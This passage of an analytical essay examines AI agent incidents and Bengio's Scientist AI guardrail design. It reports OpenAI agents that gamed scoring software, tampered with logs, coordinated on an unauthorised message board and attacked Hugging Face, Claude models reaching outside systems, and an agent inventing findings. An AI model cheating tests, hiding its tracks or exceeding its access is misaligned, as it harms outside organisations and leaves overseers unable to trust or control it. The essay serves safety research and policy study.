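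The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked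 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says in its headline that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

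The breach is good evidence that agents increase risk. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company, and a chat assistant could not have carried one out by itself. The breach is also an example of errors spreading between agents outside a simulation. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its own July incident. In MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute calls this "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents had acted beyond their authority without anyone deliberately misusing them.

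A critic can read the same events as a failure of ordinary security. The sandboxes should have kept the agents apart and away from other companies' systems. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests, which removes much of the danger whatever the model is trying to do. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for withholding access. But a leading AI company failed to enforce such limits for days. The agents' persistence is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the International AI Safety Report's February judgement, which was based partly on agents losing track of long tasks.

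The breach is weaker evidence of an abrupt change. There were so many agents because OpenAI chose to run that many. Running more copies of a model can multiply a fault very quickly, but this does not show that the fault first appears at a particular level of autonomy.

### How common such incidents are

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The paper also reports how many transcripts Anthropic searched, which most accounts omit. Anthropic found three of the incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000.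 The fourth was in a batch of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

Dividing four by 481 million would be misleading, because an agent can hardly attack a real system it cannot reach. The automated first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts. Even the figure of one in 47,000 is far below the nine in 43 at UK AISI. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while the institute also counted failed attempts, and the exercises differed too. An agent's rate of misbehaviour therefore depends partly on the task, and neither figure predicts how often the online shop's agent would misbehave while repairing a checkout.

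Counts also depend on what investigators detect. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its hacking tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute measures of a model's behaviour. Even an accurate rate would not show how serious the cheating was. According to The Decoder, UK AISI expects that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because a more capable model could do more harm and be harder to catch.

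The list of known incidents has grown. By September 2026 OpenAI had published notices about three incidents and nine further reports of misalignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in an analysis Bengio links to that loss-of-control incidents are getting worse. But the list can also grow because more agents are in use, or because people search for incidents more carefully or are more willing to publish them. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Such logs would be much more useful for tracking trends if companies also published the number of runs, with separate figures for tests and everyday use.

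### Misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign. It judged that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

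If that estimate is right, people did only a tenth to a fifth of the work, so the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. That would be a large increase in a familiar risk. But the estimate does not show how much of the reduction in human work came from autonomy, which would require knowing how long the group would have taken with a chat assistant. According to Anthropic, the agent also created work for its users, who had to check its results because it sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details.

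## Scientist AI: a system designed to predict without pursuing goals

Bengio wants developers to build powerful AI that has no goals, partly so that it can check AI systems that have them. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI, his design for such a system. He and his co-authors have published two versions of the design. The February 2025 version is a research plan without equations. The mid-2026 version covers less ground but adds a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

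### The 2025 plan

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If payments at the online shop fail every Monday, the world model might give a 70% probability to the theory that a weekly software update causes the failures, and 30% to the theory that the bank's maintenance does. If an employee then asks whether cancelling the update would help, the inference machine gives a probability of 70%. It keeps the less likely theory in the calculation, which is meant to prevent overconfidence.

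Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to speed up research, for example by asking it which experiment would best separate two theories. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. AI researchers could use it to help design more capable AI, a task the co-authors consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

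They expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, but cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as computing power increases. They argue that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. Getting closer improves safety only if that solution is safe, which the later version treats as a separate assumption.

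### Recording claims separately from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI with three stages: preparing the data, training a predictor, and checking each prediction before release.

The first stage separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The training data records that the company made the statement on a particular date, but the predictor treats the product's safety as an open question. Only direct measurements, the results of running a program, and proofs count as facts. Similarly, the predictor treats a text by someone who resists being replaced as evidence about the author's goals, not as an example to imitate.

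The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement deserves given a prior belief and all the evidence. Suppose the prior probability that the product is safe is 50%, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were unsafe. The company's statement that the product is safe then raises the probability only to about 51%, whereas a system that treated the statement as a fact would put it at 100%. Passing a laboratory test that safe products pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time would raise the probability from 50% to about 82%.

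Most text consists of claims, so the predictor might learn a lot about what people say and little about what is true. The design therefore requires the predictor to count the truth of a claim among the possible explanations for why someone made it. If a company says its product is safe, one possible explanation is that the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor true explanations because one fact can explain many statements and measurements at once. This is plausible in chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, but less certain in fields where people mostly repeat one another, and they present it as an assumption for researchers to test. They also specify what a method for sorting claims and facts must achieve, but they don't supply a finished one.

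### Training with no reward for consequences

In the second stage, the predictor learns to return a probability when given a question and its context. For harder questions, another model, called the explainer, proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor gives each statement a probability and combines them into an answer.

The central rule is that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Suppose developers rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts about the shop came true after release. A forecast that the checkout will fail tomorrow might scare off the engineer who was about to repair it, and the predictor would then score higher for having caused the failure. Training on a fixed set of past data offers no such reward, because the predictor's forecasts cannot change that data. Under the same rule, developers may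 not choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and its prior beliefs, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. The authors rule out starting from an existing language model, although they suggest using one in experiments to test the approach. Training from scratch would be more expensive.

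### The guardrail rule

The predictor may produce answers without regard to their consequences, but the software that releases them, called the guardrail, takes consequences into account. Before releasing a prediction or allowing an action, the guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead with the probability if it abstains. It makes this comparison in log-odds, which for a probability p are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The guardrail blocks any prediction or action that raises the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more.

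Suppose that the harm is a theft of card numbers from the shop, and the threshold is 2.

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance of harm if it acts | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3.0 | Blocked |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1 | Allowed |
| 10% | 40% | 1.8 | Allowed |

The first two results are sensible. The third shows a weakness of the rule, because the guardrail allows an action that adds 30 percentage points of risk after blocking one that added about two. A threshold of 2 lets the odds of harm grow about sevenfold, which matters much more when the odds are already high. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, and write that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

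Small increases in risk can also add up. If five actions in a row each raise the log-odds by 1.1, the guardrail allows all five, and a 0.1% chance of theft grows to about 20%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, called A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. It does not show that the rule for single actions keeps the total below this limit, and leaves that to whoever designs an actual system.

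### What the safety theorem proves

Training never quite reaches the honest answer, so the main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors it produces along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A_safe in total. This definition is meant for harms that no single mistake could cause. A predictor could bring one about only by underestimating the risk many times in a coordinated way.

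They group all possible predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest ones overall. The theorem states that, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in a band.

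If dangerous predictors make up at most one in a billion of any band, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. The limit rises to 1 if they make up as many as one in a thousand, or if they start at one in a billion but training can make them a billion times more common. A limit of 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

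The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell by definition, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares, so it has the same upper bound. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once the reader accepts that a suitable C_bad exists. It does not prove that C_bad or R_shell is small, and it says nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

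To argue that R_shell is small, they give the example of a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms its users. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 important messages for each of 100 users, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But if one fault, such as a habit of rating flattery as harmless, caused every mistake, the share could be close to 1%. The bound would then guarantee nothing once C_bad reached 100.

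The argument for a small C_bad is that no reward steers training towards dangerous predictors, so training could find them only by accident. Their rarity alone would not be enough, because random networks that can translate French are also extremely rare, yet training finds one because translation improves its score. Comparing predictors with the same loss narrows the issue to whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate harmless ones. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band. Finding few would prove much less, especially since random networks almost never have a low enough loss to belong to the bands that matter most.

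A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. Someone must still show that the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, and it might not be if the data contain too little information about a hazard.

### Objections and replies

A few lines of code could turn the predictor into an agent. A scaffold could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and repeat. If disabling the shop's monitoring would help, the scaffold might select that action, so the argument from instrumental goals applies again. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system can be an agent. They reply that its goal would be written in ordinary code, where people can inspect it, and that the guardrail would check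 its actions. This improves on a goal hidden in a trained network, but it does not stop someone from leaving out the guardrail, and the paper explicitly excludes misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The predictor might also develop hidden goals, since a network could form its own planning process while learning to predict. The authors reply that training would not reward such a process for changing the world, and that the process would have to distort many safety judgements consistently to do serious harm. This is a good answer for goals that training encourages, but its strength for goals that arise by accident depends on the two unmeasured quantities in the theorem.

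A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a network might encode the fact that a software patch opens a security hole and still give the patch a low probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues would make the explainer write out its reasoning in sentences and train the predictor to give those sentences consistent probabilities, so that a false explanation would tend to contradict other statements. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold information that never appears in words.

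Predictions can alter what they predict, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. The 2025 plan suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. Those predictions would not be enough for the guardrail, which has to estimate the effects of releasing an answer. The 2026 version therefore trains the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, without rewarding it for those effects. When several forecasts would each come true if released, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit, audited rules.

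The authors test this idea on a marker that moves left or right along a line. Each forecast influences the next move, so that any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to a chosen spot and remain perfectly accurate. The authors define indifference to consequences mathematically, in a way that requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. It therefore cannot favour a spot ten steps to the right over one ten steps to the left, but it could still steer the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image. The protection this gives in less simple worlds depends on how many similar symmetries exist there, which the authors do not analyse.

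The objection about competition is older than Scientist AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat "tool AI", which only gives information to people, because agents save the time a person would spend acting on the answers and can learn better by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can search databases, run programs and gather information while the predictor remains indifferent to the results. This answers much of Branwen's second point, but they forbid training the predictor on the real-world results of its own actions, and such training could be an effective way to improve it. Bengio himself expects competition to reward autonomy, which also counts against a slower alternative. Competition is less of a problem for the guardrail, because a company could add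 it to an agent it already sells.

Someone must define the harm that a guardrail looks for when it checks a capable agent, and the authors write that a definition able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say that theirs need not be so good, because the predictor is not trying to get around it. But an agent whose actions the guardrail keeps blocking might look for loopholes, much as OpenAI's agents worked for days to make scoring software accept their cheats. The safety argument does not cover deliberately misleading inputs, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or groups of predictors that interact.

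### LawZero's funding and first products

LawZero began with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the organisation will open an office in Berlin and obtain dedicated computing capacity in Canada.

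The design is well funded, but there is little evidence that it works. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026. Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

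Lu and Bengio do not expect a guardrail to be sufficient by itself, so they would combine it with limits on an agent's tools and permissions, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot detect or alter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach. UK AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5's reasoning made its attack look legitimate, suggests a demanding test for the first products. Scientist AI should treat Mythos 5's statement that the maintainer was simulated as a claim, and estimate separately whether the maintainer was real.
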